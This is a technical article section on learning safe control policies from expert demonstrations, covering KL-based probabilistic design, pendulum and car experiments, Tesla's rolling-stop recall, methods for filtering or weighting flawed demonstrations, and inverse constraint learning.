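Noise in the recordings makes the target less strict. If p and q are bell curves with the same standard deviation σ, a shift of 1 metre between them adds 1/(2σ²) nats. That is 2 nats when σ is half a metre and 0.5 when σ is a metre. With a poor position sensor, a real difference between two machines can therefore look unimportant.

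### The discrete version

With continuous states and actions, the sums become integrals that are often hard to compute. Ferrentino and colleagues use a grid instead:

1. Record each state, action and next state on both machines.
2. Round every value to the nearest point on the grid.
3. Count how often each action and each next state occurs, and convert the counts to probabilities. Add a small constant to every count to keep the divergences finite.
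4. Work backwards from the last step, solving a small optimisation problem with the constraints for every state.
5. In operation, round the current state to the grid and look up the action probabilities.

If the models and constraints do not change over time, the computer can do step 4 in advance and use the resulting first-step policy throughout.

The constants in step 3 affect safety because they make every next state, including a crash, equally likely when the data contain no examples of an action in a state. If neither machine's data contain that state and action, both distributions are uniform and their divergence is zero, as it would be for a perfect match. An action tried on the new machine in a state the experts never visited gets a positive penalty, because its outcomes are more predictable than the uniform target. With 900 states, the immediate penalty can reach ln 900, or 6.8 nats.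 If later consequences are ignored, the policy could therefore favour an untested action over a tested one by a factor of 900. Designers can prevent this by banning actions that nobody has tried in that state.

The grid also limits the size of problem the method can handle. Ferrentino and colleagues' settings imply about 30 values each for a pendulum's angle and speed, or 900 states. A machine with six such variables would have 729 million states. In *Policy Learning via Fully Probabilistic Design*, Fakhimi Derakhshan and Guy also list heavy computation as a weakness of the standard method.

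### Published experiments

Two of the tests are simulations of a pendulum that a motor has to swing up and hold upright. Garrabé and Russo took their demonstrations from a pendulum with a mass of 0.5 kg and controlled one of 1 kg. At each step, the computer planned two steps ahead and applied only the first action. Across 50 simulations, the heavier pendulum swung up with a movement similar to the demonstrations. A conventional predictive controller in the same survey looked about ten times as far ahead. Garrabé and Russo suggest that good demonstrations make it unnecessary to plan far ahead, because the expert's choices already take the future into account. By the same reasoning, a controller that plans only a few steps ahead depends more on the expert's judgement.

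Ferrentino and colleagues changed the length as well as the mass. They simulated 100 demonstrations on a pendulum of 0.5 kg and 0.2 metres, then controlled a pendulum of 1 kg and 0.4 metres, planning ten steps ahead with each step lasting a hundredth of a second. The computed policy held the larger pendulum upright, even when they limited it to half the maximum torque. A policy moved unchanged from one pendulum to the other failed, which is good evidence that modelling both pendulums was worthwhile.

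However, their controller always applied the most probable action instead of drawing one at random, so its behaviour did not follow the distribution that the theory optimises. This can make the controller more or less safe. At the junction, the car would always wait, which lowers the unsafe rate to 1%. But if the experts had gone 60% of the time, going would still have a probability of 56% after the penalty, so the car would always go and 10% of its next states would be unsafe.

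Gagliardi and Russo drove a Toyota Prius 100 times along a 300-metre stretch of road where cars leaving University College Dublin join a highway. They chose the 20 smoothest drives as examples and computed a policy for the car's speed at each position. They required its average speed to equal that of the examples and its variance to be four times as large, because they did not want to rely too heavily on the examples. The average speeds matched, as required.

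This result shows that the constraints work, but provides little evidence about safe merging. The state contained only the car's position, with no information about other traffic. All the data came from the same car, so the experiment did not test transfer to a different vehicle. The researchers also approximated the final policy by a truncated bell curve, so once its average and variance were fixed, the KL objective had almost no effect on it.

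### Whether the demonstrations must be good

Fakhimi Derakhshan and Guy write that the expert's actions "generally need not to be optimal". Whether this is true depends on where the target comes from. If designers estimate the whole target from demonstrations on the machine they want to control, and add no constraints, then p and q are the same. Every penalty at the last step is then zero, and the expert's policy is the best one for that step. V is therefore also zero, so the same holds at every earlier step, and the calculation returns the expert's policy exactly, including its mistakes.

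The claim is more plausible if the plants differ or if designers specify the outcomes themselves. Gagliardi and Russo note that the expert's policy is then generally not the best one for the new target, so the calculation can improve on it. But the improvement can be tiny, as at the junction, where the unsafe rate fell from 5.5% to 5.2%. Gagliardi and Russo mention that designers can also replace the expert's action probabilities with a uniform distribution, which removes any preference for the expert's good habits as well as the bad ones.

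Fakhimi Derakhshan and Guy report that their version, which learns the policy directly from data, did better than the standard calculation in simulated examples when the model of the plant was wrong.

### Targets that the plant cannot match

If the target gives an outcome zero probability, any action that might cause that outcome has an infinite penalty, and the policy never chooses it. This is useful as long as at least one action avoids the outcome. At the junction, waiting and going could both cause it, so both penalties are infinite and the formula becomes zero divided by zero, even though waiting is ten times as safe as going. Every earlier action that might lead to the junction gets an infinite penalty too.

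This is likely to happen with real machines, since disturbances can make almost any outcome possible. The small constants in the discrete version avoid the problem by giving every outcome some probability, but designers can then no longer prohibit an outcome by giving it zero probability.

A target can also be possible in principle but unachievable in practice. Suppose the experts' car stopped within 20 metres and a loaded van needs 30. The calculation still produces a policy, and the van may brake earlier if the horizon is long enough to include the missed stop. A horizon of ten 0.01-second steps is too short, because the van covers only 1.4 metres in that time at 50 km/h. The value of V at the start of the run measures how far the best available policy is from the target over the planned steps. A large value is a reason not to use the controller, but a small value does not make it safe,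 as in the junction example.

Designers may also doubt the target, for example because they have few demonstrations. Shafiei, Rodrigues and Russo (2026), in *Free-Energy Minimizing Policies Under Generative Model Ambiguity*, plan for the worst target distribution within a chosen KL divergence of the estimated one. They consider only targets that give some probability to everything the plant can do, which keeps the penalties finite. They tested the method on a simulated pendulum, using a target they wrote by hand and allowing for more error at high speeds and torques. In 100 simulations, their controller held the pendulum upright, but they did not compare it with one that used the original target without allowing for error.

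At the junction, the worst nearby target is stricter. An allowance of 0.005 nats roughly doubles the penalty for going, to 0.30, but lowers the unsafe rate only to 4.8%.

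## Finding and correcting the experts' own errors

Designers have to find and remove the experts' mistakes if they do not want a policy to copy them. How hard this is depends on how each mistake got into the record.

### Five kinds of error

A *slip* is a chance error, such as glancing away just as a pedestrian steps out. A *shared habit* is a wrong action that most of the experts take in the same situation. A *shortcut* saves time at a small risk that has not yet led to harm. A *wrong belief* leads an expert to act sensibly but wrongly, as when a driver looks in only one direction because he mistakenly thinks a side road is one-way. *Selection* happens when whoever compiles the record drops the failed runs.

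| Error | More data from the same experts | More experts | A closer fit to the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Shows that it is rare | Shows that it is rare | Copies it at the recorded rate |
| Shared habit | No help | Helps only if the new experts have different habits | Copies it more exactly |
| Shortcut | Helps only if the harm eventually appears | Helps if some of them avoid it | Copies it |
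| Wrong belief | Helps only if the expert learns the truth | Helps if the others know better | Copies its effects |
| Selection | No help while someone still drops the failures | No help, for the same reason | Copies the runs that remain |

Shortcuts are hard to notice because most records are too short to include the harm they cause. If a shortcut causes a collision once in 100,000 uses, a record with 10,000 uses has about a 90% chance of containing no collision. A fleet that takes the shortcut ten million times a year would have about 100 collisions a year.

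Keeping only successful demonstrations can make a risky method look perfect. Suppose people controlling a robot arm use a fast grip in half of their attempts, which works 60% of the time, and a careful grip in the other half, which works 95% of the time. Out of 1,000 attempts, 300 fast ones and 475 careful ones succeed. In a dataset of only these successes, 39% of the runs use the fast grip, and it never fails. A policy that copies this mix exactly will fail in about 19% of its attempts. Dropping the failures helped a little, since the people failed 22.5% of the time, but it also removed the evidence that the fast grip was less reliable.

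### What averaging removes

Let the error in expert *i*'s action on run *j* be

eᵢⱼ = b + hᵢ + zᵢⱼ,

where b is the error that all the experts share, hᵢ is expert *i*'s own habit and zᵢⱼ is a slip. Suppose the habits and slips are independent and average zero, with variances σₕ² and σ_z². The average over m experts with n runs each then has an expected error of b and a variance of

σₕ²/m + σ_z²/(mn).

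More runs from the same people shrink only the second term. More people shrink both. Neither changes b.

For example, suppose drivers ought to leave 1.5 metres when they overtake a cyclist but leave 1.1 metres on average. The standard deviation is 0.2 metres between drivers' usual distances and 0.3 metres between passes by the same driver. With 100 drivers and 100 passes each, the designers would estimate the average distance with a standard error of only 2 centimetres, but that average is 40 centimetres too short.

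Averaging the experts' actions removes occasional slips, but a policy that samples from the recorded distribution will repeat them. Averaging can be dangerous when there are two ways round a stopped van, because the average of the two routes may lead into it. In such cases designers can take the most common action instead. If each driver independently fails to slow for a pedestrian 5% of the time, the majority of five drivers fails only about 0.1% of the time. But if 99.5% of drivers roll through a stop sign, the majority of five would come to a full stop only about once in 800,000 times, so taking the majority action would almost eliminate the correct behaviour.

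### Rolling through stop signs

The 99.5% figure is based on a remark from August 2023, when Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, live-streamed a drive through Palo Alto to show version 12 of the company's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD). Kothari (2023), in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive*, reports that Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, cited Tesla data showing that only 0.5% of people actually stop at stop signs. According to Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo*, Musk had first put the figure at 5%, and the corrected figure is the share of drivers who come to a complete stop at *all* stop signs.

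Depending on the version, the figure could mean that drivers almost never stop fully or that they usually do. If drivers stopped fully at 90% of signs, and each stop was independent, only about 0.5% of them would stop fully at 50 signs in a row. Neither account gives a method or a sample size.

Musk said that version 11 had over 300,000 lines of C++ code and version 12 had basically none. Version 12 had no code for stopping at stop signs because it learned from videos of Tesla drivers. Musk also said that Tesla had artificially trained it to obey stop signs because regulators insisted. Kothari writes that during the drive the car slowed at one stop sign without halting and drove over the painted marker. The car could therefore still fail to stop after the extra training, but this one incident doesn't show how often it did.

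Neither account explains how Tesla did this training. One option is to give full stops more weight. If they made up 0.5% of the examples, each would need about 20,000 times the weight of a rolling stop to account for 99% of the training signal. Tesla could also train only on full stops. But if people mostly stop fully when somebody is crossing, the policy may learn to stop for pedestrians rather than for the sign.

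#### The earlier programmed function

Tesla had already had to withdraw a rolling stop that it had programmed deliberately. The company released the function in October 2020 to drivers with early access to FSD. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), filed with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, lists seven conditions for it to work:

1. The driver had switched it on.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop, a junction where every road has a stop sign.
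3. The car was travelling below 5.6 mph (9 km/h).
4. It detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
6. It had a sufficient view as it approached.
7. Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. Tesla discussed the function with NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022 and decided the next day to disable it through a software update. The recall covered 53,822 vehicles. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries related to the function, but the report does not give the number of rolling stops, so this is weak evidence about the risk.

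NHTSA said that failing to stop at a stop sign "can increase the risk of a crash" (recall summary, copied in Justia's *TESLA MODEL X 2022*). Musk disagreed, writing on Twitter that "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022), but Tesla told owners in its letter, *IMPORTANT SAFETY RECALL*, that it had decided there was a safety-related defect.

The recall shows that the regulator objected to rolling stops even at walking pace through an apparently empty junction. It is not evidence that imitation leads to rolling stops, because engineers wrote this function. A second recall in February 2023, also before version 12, covered all 362,758 vehicles with FSD Beta, and Fortune (2023) lists failing to come to a complete stop among the examples.

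Later reports concern learned software but don't identify the cause. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas. Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About 'Mad Max' Driver Assistance Mode* (2025) puts the number of reported traffic violations at 58, including 14 crashes. The same month, EVXL's *NHTSA Investigates Tesla's 'Mad Max' FSD Mode After Drivers Report Routine Speeding* (2025) described videos of cars rolling through stop signs in Mad Max, a more aggressive driving mode. The cars may have learned this from human drivers, or it may have come from Tesla's design of the mode. NHTSA said of the mode that the person behind the wheel is fully responsible for obeying traffic laws.

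#### Local habit and the law

It is reasonable to argue that cars should drive as local people do, because drivers predict each other partly from habit. Someone who expects the car in front to roll through a stop sign may follow too closely and hit it when it stops. At an all-way stop, people also use small movements to show who will go first. But this argument gives little support to Tesla's programmed rolling stop, which worked only when the car detected no relevant traffic nearby, so there was almost nobody to coordinate with.

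American traffic law requires a full stop, which also gives a driver time to notice a cyclist they missed at first. Tesla's conditions depended on what the car detected, so they did not protect a cyclist it had missed. The same perception fault could also recur at many junctions across a fleet, whereas different human drivers miss different things.

Designers can get much of the coordination benefit without copying the violation. A car can brake early and gently, giving the driver behind time to react, and still stop at the line. It can learn how to slow down and when to move off by imitation, while a written rule covers the stop itself.

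This design would score badly on the measures of distance from the experts. If only 0.5% of recorded drivers stop fully, a policy that always stops fully has a total variation distance of 0.995 from them on that decision (close to the maximum of 1) and a reverse KL divergence of about 5.3 nats. A run-time monitor built from the same record could raise an alarm every time the car stopped fully, as the law requires.

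### Errors that people make when teaching robots

Research on imitation has often used artificial errors, partly because they are easy to produce. In *Self Supervised Detection of Incorrect Human Demonstrations*, Sojib and Begum (2024) collected real errors from 15 people with no experience of robotics, who controlled a robot arm by tilting and turning a phone. Their dataset has 1,200 demonstrations of three simulated tasks and two real-world tasks.

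The novices made two main kinds of error. In clumsy runs, they struggled with the controls and wandered into irrelevant positions before finishing the task, while in failed runs they did not finish. For comparison, the dataset also includes deliberate errors, such as picking up a spoon efficiently and then throwing it on the table. Sojib and Begum replaced 20% of a set of expert demonstrations with one kind of error at a time, trained the same type of policy on each mixture, and measured how often each policy succeeded.

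| Task | Expert runs only | 20% clumsy | 20% failed | 20% deliberately wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a block (simulated) | 99% | 73% | 71% | 78% |
| Moving a can (simulated) | 69% | 60% | 59% | 64% |
| Fitting a square nut (simulated) | 57% | 25% | 23% | 45% |
| Closing a drawer (real) | 100% | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| Moving a spoon (real) | 100% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

Clumsy runs did about as much damage as failed ones, although every clumsy run completed the task. Keeping only successful demonstrations would therefore not have solved the problem. Some of the damage may come from mixing two styles of control, since one skilled person did the expert runs for four of the tasks. The real-robot results are all multiples of 10%, which suggests there were few trials.

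#### Why random noise is a poor substitute

Bad demonstrations are commonly made by replacing some of a trained policy's actions with random ones. These errors are usually spread thinly over many states and have no consistent direction, so good examples outnumber them. A struggling person, by contrast, makes a series of related mistakes in one place and may return to it several times. A few novices can therefore supply most of the examples of what to do there, as a few careless drivers can for driving too close to the car in front.

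This is a problem for methods that favour the most common action in each state. One such method is BCND, which its developers had tested only on artificial errors. When Sojib and Begum trained it on the sets in which 20% of the human runs had failed, it succeeded in at most 22% of attempts on any task. The comparison was somewhat unfair to BCND, because it used a simpler network than the other policies and nobody tuned its settings.

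Random errors can also do serious harm. In three simulated walking and running tasks, replacing 20% of the demonstrations with randomly disturbed ones lowered the score of ordinary cloning by 8%, 6% and 55%. But human errors can be useful. Sojib and Begum mention an earlier dataset in which people's inefficient routes covered more states and so made a policy more robust.

### Data that are easy to copy

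One definition of data quality deals with how well a policy can learn from the data, and leaves aside whether the behaviour is right. Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, call a dataset good if the policy trained on it stays in the states that the demonstrator visits. They bound the departure from those states over a run of H steps:

KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E) ≤ (1/H) Σₜ (H − t) dₜ,

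where ρ_π and ρ_E here are the undiscounted shares of time that the policy and the demonstrator spend in each state, and dₜ is the average KL divergence between their actions in the states the policy reaches at step t. In a run of 100 steps, a divergence of 0.1 nats at the first step adds 0.1 to the bound, while the same divergence at the last step adds only 0.001. As in the classical bound for cloning, early errors matter most.

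Belkhale and colleagues tested this on data from people and machines. A greater variety of states did not always go with success, although many earlier methods had tried to maximise that variety. In several human datasets, policies were often worse when actions in the same state were less consistent. This is useful advice for collecting demonstrations, but it assumes that they are all successful. Data from drivers who all rolled through stop signs at the same speed would count as excellent by this definition, even though the driving was unsafe.

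### Filtering and weighting

Sojib and Begum's own remedy, called BED, looks for demonstrations that disagree with the rest. It gives each run *i* a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and adjusts the weights and a policy together to minimise

Σᵢ wᵢLᵢ + k(mN − Σᵢ wᵢ)².

Lᵢ is the average squared difference between the policy's actions and those in run *i*, N is the number of runs, and m is the share of runs the designers believe are good. The constant k sets how closely the total weight must match that share. A run that conflicts with the others has a large Lᵢ, so lowering its weight reduces the total error. The policy then fits the remaining runs better, which makes the conflicting run stand out more. The full version also compares the paths of whole runs.

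Removing the runs that BED rejected raised the success rate on all five tasks whose data included failed runs. The rate rose from 71% to 90% for lifting the block, from 23% to 52% for fitting the nut, and from 0% to 100% for closing the drawer. Across the five tasks, BED missed 15 of 104 failed runs, but it missed 27 of 104 runs in which a skilled person deliberately pursued the wrong goal. Those runs look more like good ones because the person moves smoothly and consistently.

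BED needs no labels, but it assumes that good runs outnumber bad ones and resemble one another more than bad ones do. Both assumptions are reasonable for novices learning to pick up a spoon. If 99.5% of drivers roll through stop signs, the first assumption is false, and BED would tend to discard the runs in which drivers stopped.

Other methods weight each example by an estimate of how likely it is to be expert behaviour. Discriminator-weighted behavioural cloning (DWBC) trains a classifier to tell a small trusted set of demonstrations from the rest, then uses its output to set the weights. The method relies on outside information because somebody has to vouch for the trusted set. In *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested DWBC with a contaminated trusted set. When only a third of the trusted examples came from experts,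 DWBC succeeded in 34.7% of attempts at a simulated task of putting a lid on a box, compared with 50.0% for plain cloning.

One can also estimate each demonstrator's skill and give the better demonstrators more weight. This requires knowing who made each run, and Sojib and Begum point out that a novice's skill changes with practice.

### Ranking runs and labelling bad ones

Sometimes people can say which of two runs is better without being able to score either. Ranking methods such as T-REX use these comparisons to learn a reward function. If run A has a total learned reward of R_A and run B has R_B, the model's probability that A is better is

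e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B)).

Training adjusts the reward until these probabilities agree with the human rankings. The outside information is the judgement of the rankers, who can place a full stop above a rolling stop if they know the law.

*SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) describes methods such as D-REX that produce the ranking automatically. They add different amounts of noise to an imitation policy, run it, and assume that noisier runs are worse. These methods don't need human judgement, but they rely on that assumption and need an environment to run the policy in. They cannot correct an error that all the experts share. If every expert rolls through stop signs, the imitation policy learns to do the same, and its runs with the least noise rank highest.

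#### SafeMIL

SafeMIL needs only a small set of runs labelled unsafe, for example because the driver ran a red light. Nobody has to mark which moment in a run was unsafe.

1. A program draws a group of K runs from the unsafe set and another K from a large unlabelled set.
2. It trains a cost function, which gives each state-action pair a value between 0 and 1, so that the unsafe group has the higher average total.
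3. It adds up the cost C of each unlabelled run and clones these runs with weights of e^(−C/β). A smaller β penalises costly runs more heavily.

The program compares groups because a single unlabelled run may be just as unsafe as the labelled ones. If a share α of the unlabelled runs is safe, a group of K contains at least one safe run with probability 1 − (1 − α)ᴷ. With α at 10%, the probability is 10% for a single run and 81% for a group of 16. But if only 0.5% of the runs are safe, even a group of 128, the largest that Burnwal and colleagues tried, has a 47% chance of containing a safe run.

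Researchers tested SafeMIL on six simulated tasks with speed limits or hazards, using 50 labelled runs and 200 unlabelled ones. It generally learned safer policies than the alternatives and still did the tasks well, although a version of T-REX was safer on one of the hazard tasks. The labels were unusually reliable because the researchers took the unsafe runs from the quarter with the worst hidden safety scores in the simulator. Labels based on accident reports or human judgements would be less consistent.

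#### OSIL

A later method by the same researchers considers the long-term consequences of each action. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, also learn a cost function from labelled unsafe runs, but train the policy to minimise

−E[ln π(a | s)] + αE[Q(s₀, π(s₀))].

The first term is ordinary cloning of the unlabelled runs. In the second, Q estimates the total cost from the start of a run if the policy stays in control, and α here sets its weight. An action that looks harmless but usually leads to trouble can therefore have a high cost. An earlier method, SafeDICE, assumed that each unlabelled run was either clearly safe or clearly unsafe, but OSIL allows for runs in between.

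OSIL did worse on one hazard task as the number of labelled runs fell from 50 to 5, because the examples no longer covered all the kinds of unsafe behaviour. OSIL also assumes that the unlabelled runs are good at the task itself. Both methods can find more examples of a danger that people already recognise, but they won't penalise an unlabelled shortcut unless it resembles a labelled one.

### Tracing a violation to the demonstrations behind it

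When a policy breaks a rule in testing, designers may want to know which demonstrations taught it to do so. They could remove each one in turn and retrain, but this is usually far too slow. An *influence function* estimates the effect without retraining. For a demonstration ξ and an outcome F, it is

I(ξ) = −∇F(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(ξ; θ),

where θ stands for the policy's parameters, ℓ is its training loss on the demonstration, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the whole training loss. The last factor is the direction in which the demonstration pulls the parameters. H⁻¹ converts that pull into a change in the parameters, and the first factor converts the change into an effect on the outcome.

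Suppose a policy has a single parameter, its speed at the stop line, and training with the loss ½(θ − a)² sets it to the average recorded speed of 5 mph, so H is 1. If the outcome is the speed itself, a driver who crossed at 9 mph has an influence of −(5 − 9) = 4, and one who stopped has an influence of −5. Giving the first driver more weight would make the policy faster, and giving the second more weight would make it slower. But if every driver crossed at 5 mph, every influence would be zero. No single demonstration would be responsible for the policy's speed, because the others would produce the same speed without it.

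*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to find the demonstrations that help or harm a robot's success. It scores each test run of the trained policy as +1 for success or −1 for failure. For each demonstration, it estimates how much the demonstration encouraged the actions in each run, multiplies that estimate by the run's score, and adds up the products. Demonstrations that mostly encouraged the actions in failed runs get low totals. On a simulated benchmark, policies trained on less than a third of the data, chosen in this way, matched the best published results. Successful demonstrations can still harm a policy, and the method can find them because it measures success in the policy's runs instead of in the demonstrations.

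The outside information is whether each test run succeeded or failed, and someone has to run the policy to get it. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) adds that scoring a full dataset takes about as much computing as training the policy, and that the scores can be very noisy with few test runs.

*IF-CPS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies influence functions to safety by estimating how each demonstration affects a smooth penalty that rises as the machine approaches or crosses a limit. Designers therefore have to specify the limits, and one of the method's three variants also needs a model of the machine. The researchers put faulty demonstrations into sets of 100 for six simulated tasks, then measured the chance that a faulty demonstration would score higher than a good one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. At a fault rate of 10%, the method reached 1.00 for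 a pendulum and 0.92 for a heating system, compared with 0.63 and 0.50 for ordinary influence functions.

The method did better than ordinary influence functions in 18 of 24 settings, but the results varied widely, with only three repetitions. For the pendulum, the figure fell to 0.53 when 15% of the demonstrations were faulty. In sets with 20 faulty runs, removing the 30 highest-scoring runs caught 12 to 20 of the faulty ones, depending on the task, while removing 30 at random would catch about 6. The faults were artificial, so real human errors could be harder to find.

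### Written critiques

A weight or cost can mark an action as bad without showing what was wrong with it. Yang and colleagues therefore train policies with short written descriptions of the current stage of the task, whether the action is good, and how the movement should change. A language model learns to predict these descriptions from states and actions. The policy then learns to choose actions that would get the same description as the expert's.

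This raised the success rate from 54.8% with plain cloning to 80.4% for putting a lid on a box, and from 34.4% to 47.2% for pushing two blocks to their targets. The rate barely improved for inserting a peg into a tight hole (66.4% to 67.2%), which depends on precise movements that are hard to put into words.

The descriptions come from a program that applies hand-written rules to features such as the distance to an object. The outside information is therefore someone's knowledge of what good behaviour looks like, normally with a trusted set of expert runs. Yang and colleagues also tried having o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, write the descriptions. Success on the box task fell to 55.2%, about the same as when they shuffled the original descriptions. The movement advice in o4-mini's descriptions matched the program's only 18.8% of the time.

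Newer models may do much better. A language model may also supply facts that are missing from the record, such as the rule that drivers have to stop at stop signs.

### What a log cannot reveal

Every remedy above depends on a label, a score, a rule or an assumption from outside the log, and none can do without it. Consider two explanations for a log in which every driver rolls through empty junctions. Under explanation A, rolling is acceptable there and the drivers are right. Under explanation B, it is wrong and they all share a bad habit. Both predict exactly the same recordings, so by Bayes' rule

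P(A | log) / P(B | log) = [P(log | A) / P(log | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)] = P(A) / P(B).

Reading the log does not change the odds. A million more recordings or a better algorithm would not change them either, because any algorithm that uses only the log has to give the same answer in both cases.

The result is less strict when experts disagree or when the log includes outcomes. Disagreement shows that some drivers may be wrong, but not which ones. BED assumes the minority is wrong, which is sensible for clumsy beginners but not for stop signs, where the majority is wrong. Recorded collisions can also be evidence against a habit, once somebody has specified that collisions are bad, but rare collisions provide very little. Suppose rolling through stop signs causes one collision per million junctions if explanation A is true and two if B is true. A log of 100,000 junctions without a collision would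 shift the odds by only about 10%, in favor of A.

Designers therefore need to decide which parts of the experts' behaviour they can check against an independent standard. Traffic law covers stop signs, and physics gives the distance a car needs to stop. An idealised driver such as Waymo's NIEON is attentive by definition, however common inattention is in real traffic. Keeping failed runs and recording why they failed takes little effort and provides the labels that several of these methods need. For habits that break no written rule and have not yet hurt anyone, the best option may be to ask people from elsewhere to review the recordings, since they are less likely to have the same habits.

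## Inferring safety limits from what experts avoid

Designers can learn more from a log if they also know what the experts were trying to achieve. *Inverse constraint learning* uses that knowledge to infer constraints from the faster routes that experts avoid. Designers can then apply a constraint to tasks that no expert has demonstrated, which they cannot do with a cloned policy.

### What a detour shows

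Suppose a warehouse robot has to travel between two cells in the same row of a grid. Three cells, X, Y and Z, lie between them, so the direct route takes four moves. The expert instead goes up a row, across and back down, which takes six. The direct route is the only shorter one, so if the expert always takes the shortest allowed route, at least one of the three cells must be forbidden. The detour does not show which, because seven combinations fit it: any one of the cells, any two, or all three.

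Demonstrations of other tasks can narrow this down. In a second task, the expert crosses the row from top to bottom through X, so X is allowed. In a third, the expert has to get from the cell above Z to the cell below it. Going through Z would take two moves, but the expert takes four to go around the end of the row. Z is the only intermediate cell on the shorter route, so Z is forbidden.

The table shows how the probabilities change if each cell starts with a 10% chance of being forbidden, independently of the others. It leaves out any information in the expert's choice between equally short routes.

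| Demonstrations so far | X forbidden | Y forbidden | Z forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The detour | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| Also the crossing through X | 0% | 53% | 53% |
| Also the route round Z | 0% | 10% | 100% |

Y returns to 10% in the last row because Z alone explains the first detour. Y stays uncertain until an expert has a reason to cross it.

Yoo and Seo (2025) point out in *DIAL* that programs learning from demonstrations of a single task tend to treat every unexplored area as unsafe. The resulting policies are too cautious, and a new task may have no permitted solution. Yoo and Seo therefore prefer demonstrations of several tasks, although these are harder to collect.

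### The learning loop

Nobody can list the possible combinations when states are continuous, so programs search for a constraint by trial and error. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* describes a loop of this kind:

1. Start with a cost function c that is zero everywhere, so that nothing is forbidden.
2. Train a policy to earn as much of the known reward as possible while keeping its total cost below a small limit.
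3. Compare where this policy goes with where the expert goes. Raise the cost of states that the policy visits more than the expert does, and lower it for states that the expert visits more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the policy no longer goes where the expert does not.

Step 3 looks for the cost function that maximises

J(π, c) − J(π_E, c),

where J(π, c) is the average total cost of a run under the policy π, and π_E is the expert's policy. With several tasks, the program adds up the differences and looks for one cost function that fits them all. The comparison resembles the one in occupancy matching, except that the policy is also pursuing a known reward.

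In the warehouse, the first policy goes straight through X, Y and Z. The program raises the cost of all three, the next policy takes the detour, and the loop stops. The program has forbidden all three cells, although the evidence shows only that at least one is forbidden. Adding the second task corrects part of this error. The expert crosses X in that task, so a policy that avoids X differs from the expert, and the next update lowers the cost of X.

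*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* proves that even an ideal version of the loop finds the states from which no policy can prevent a failure, rather than the failure itself. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 14 metres to stop, so the inferred constraint would rule out driving at that speed within 14 metres of a wall. A lorry that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs 24 metres, so a limit inferred from car drivers could let the lorry hit the wall.

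### Why the loop can need unsafe runs

The first policy in the loop has no constraint, so it takes the shortcut. Later policies go wherever the penalty is still too low. The program learns what to forbid from these violations, which are harmless in a simulator but could injure someone if a real machine carried them out.

Designers can avoid causing new violations by using recordings of earlier runs. ICSDICE, a method from 2024, compares expert runs with a fixed set of other runs and looks for behaviour that earns more reward than the expert's. But Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) point out in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* that the policies that produced those other runs may have already broken the constraint. Such recordings also may not exist for a new machine.

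### CF-KKT

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed a method that simulates the violations instead, called Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT). It is named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which the best solution to a constrained problem normally must satisfy. Roughly, if a small change to the expert's behaviour would increase the reward, a constraint must be blocking that change.

For example, suppose a driver's reward is simply the speed v, and the unknown constraint is v − θ ≤ 0. The conditions are

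1 − λ = 0, λ ≥ 0 and λ(v − θ) = 0.

In the first equation, 1 is the rate at which reward rises with speed, and λ is the strength of the constraint's opposing effect. The two must be equal, so λ is 1. The last equation then requires θ to equal v, so if the driver was driving at 50 km/h, the limit is 50 km/h.

When designers know the form of the constraint and need only a number, one demonstration may be enough. Zhang and colleagues recovered the squared radius of an obstacle exactly for a simulated quadcopter (64), and as 0.048 instead of 0.04 for a swimming robot. When the form is unknown, CF-KKT represents the constraint with a neural network:

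1. One network learns to predict the next state from the expert's recorded states and actions. Another estimates how much reward the expert goes on to earn from each state.
2. A third network gives each state and action a value c, which should be positive if the constraint forbids them. For the expert's own behaviour, training penalises positive values, large negative values and departures from the KKT conditions.
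3. The program takes stretches of 24 recorded steps and makes 64 randomly altered versions of the actions in each stretch.
4. It simulates each altered version and the original with the learned model. It keeps an altered version if the reward over the 24 steps, plus the estimated reward afterwards, is higher than the original's.
5. Training pushes the average value of c over each altered version it keeps above a positive margin.

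Step 5 uses the same argument as the warehouse detour. If the expert's run has the highest reward the constraint allows, and the predictions are exact, then any sequence with a higher reward must violate the constraint at least once. The argument does not show which of the 24 steps contain the violation, yet the program raises the average value of c over all of them. Zhang and colleagues checked how much this mattered, using labels withheld from the program. On each of five tasks, at least 92% of the sequences it kept contained a violation, and between 75% and 100% of the states in them were violations. The shortcut therefore did little harm here, but it would do more where a brief violation leads to a long stretch of safe, high-reward behaviour.

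#### Results

The five tasks used simulated walking and running robots, each with a hidden limit. CF-KKT learned each constraint from about 50,000 steps of expert behaviour. ICSDICE had the same data and another 200,000 steps from other policies. The table shows how many steps out of 1,000, on average, policies trained with each method's constraint violated the limit.

| Robot and hidden limit | ICSDICE | CF-KKT |
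|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Ant, joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Hopper, foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| Half-cheetah, position | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Walker, forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 |

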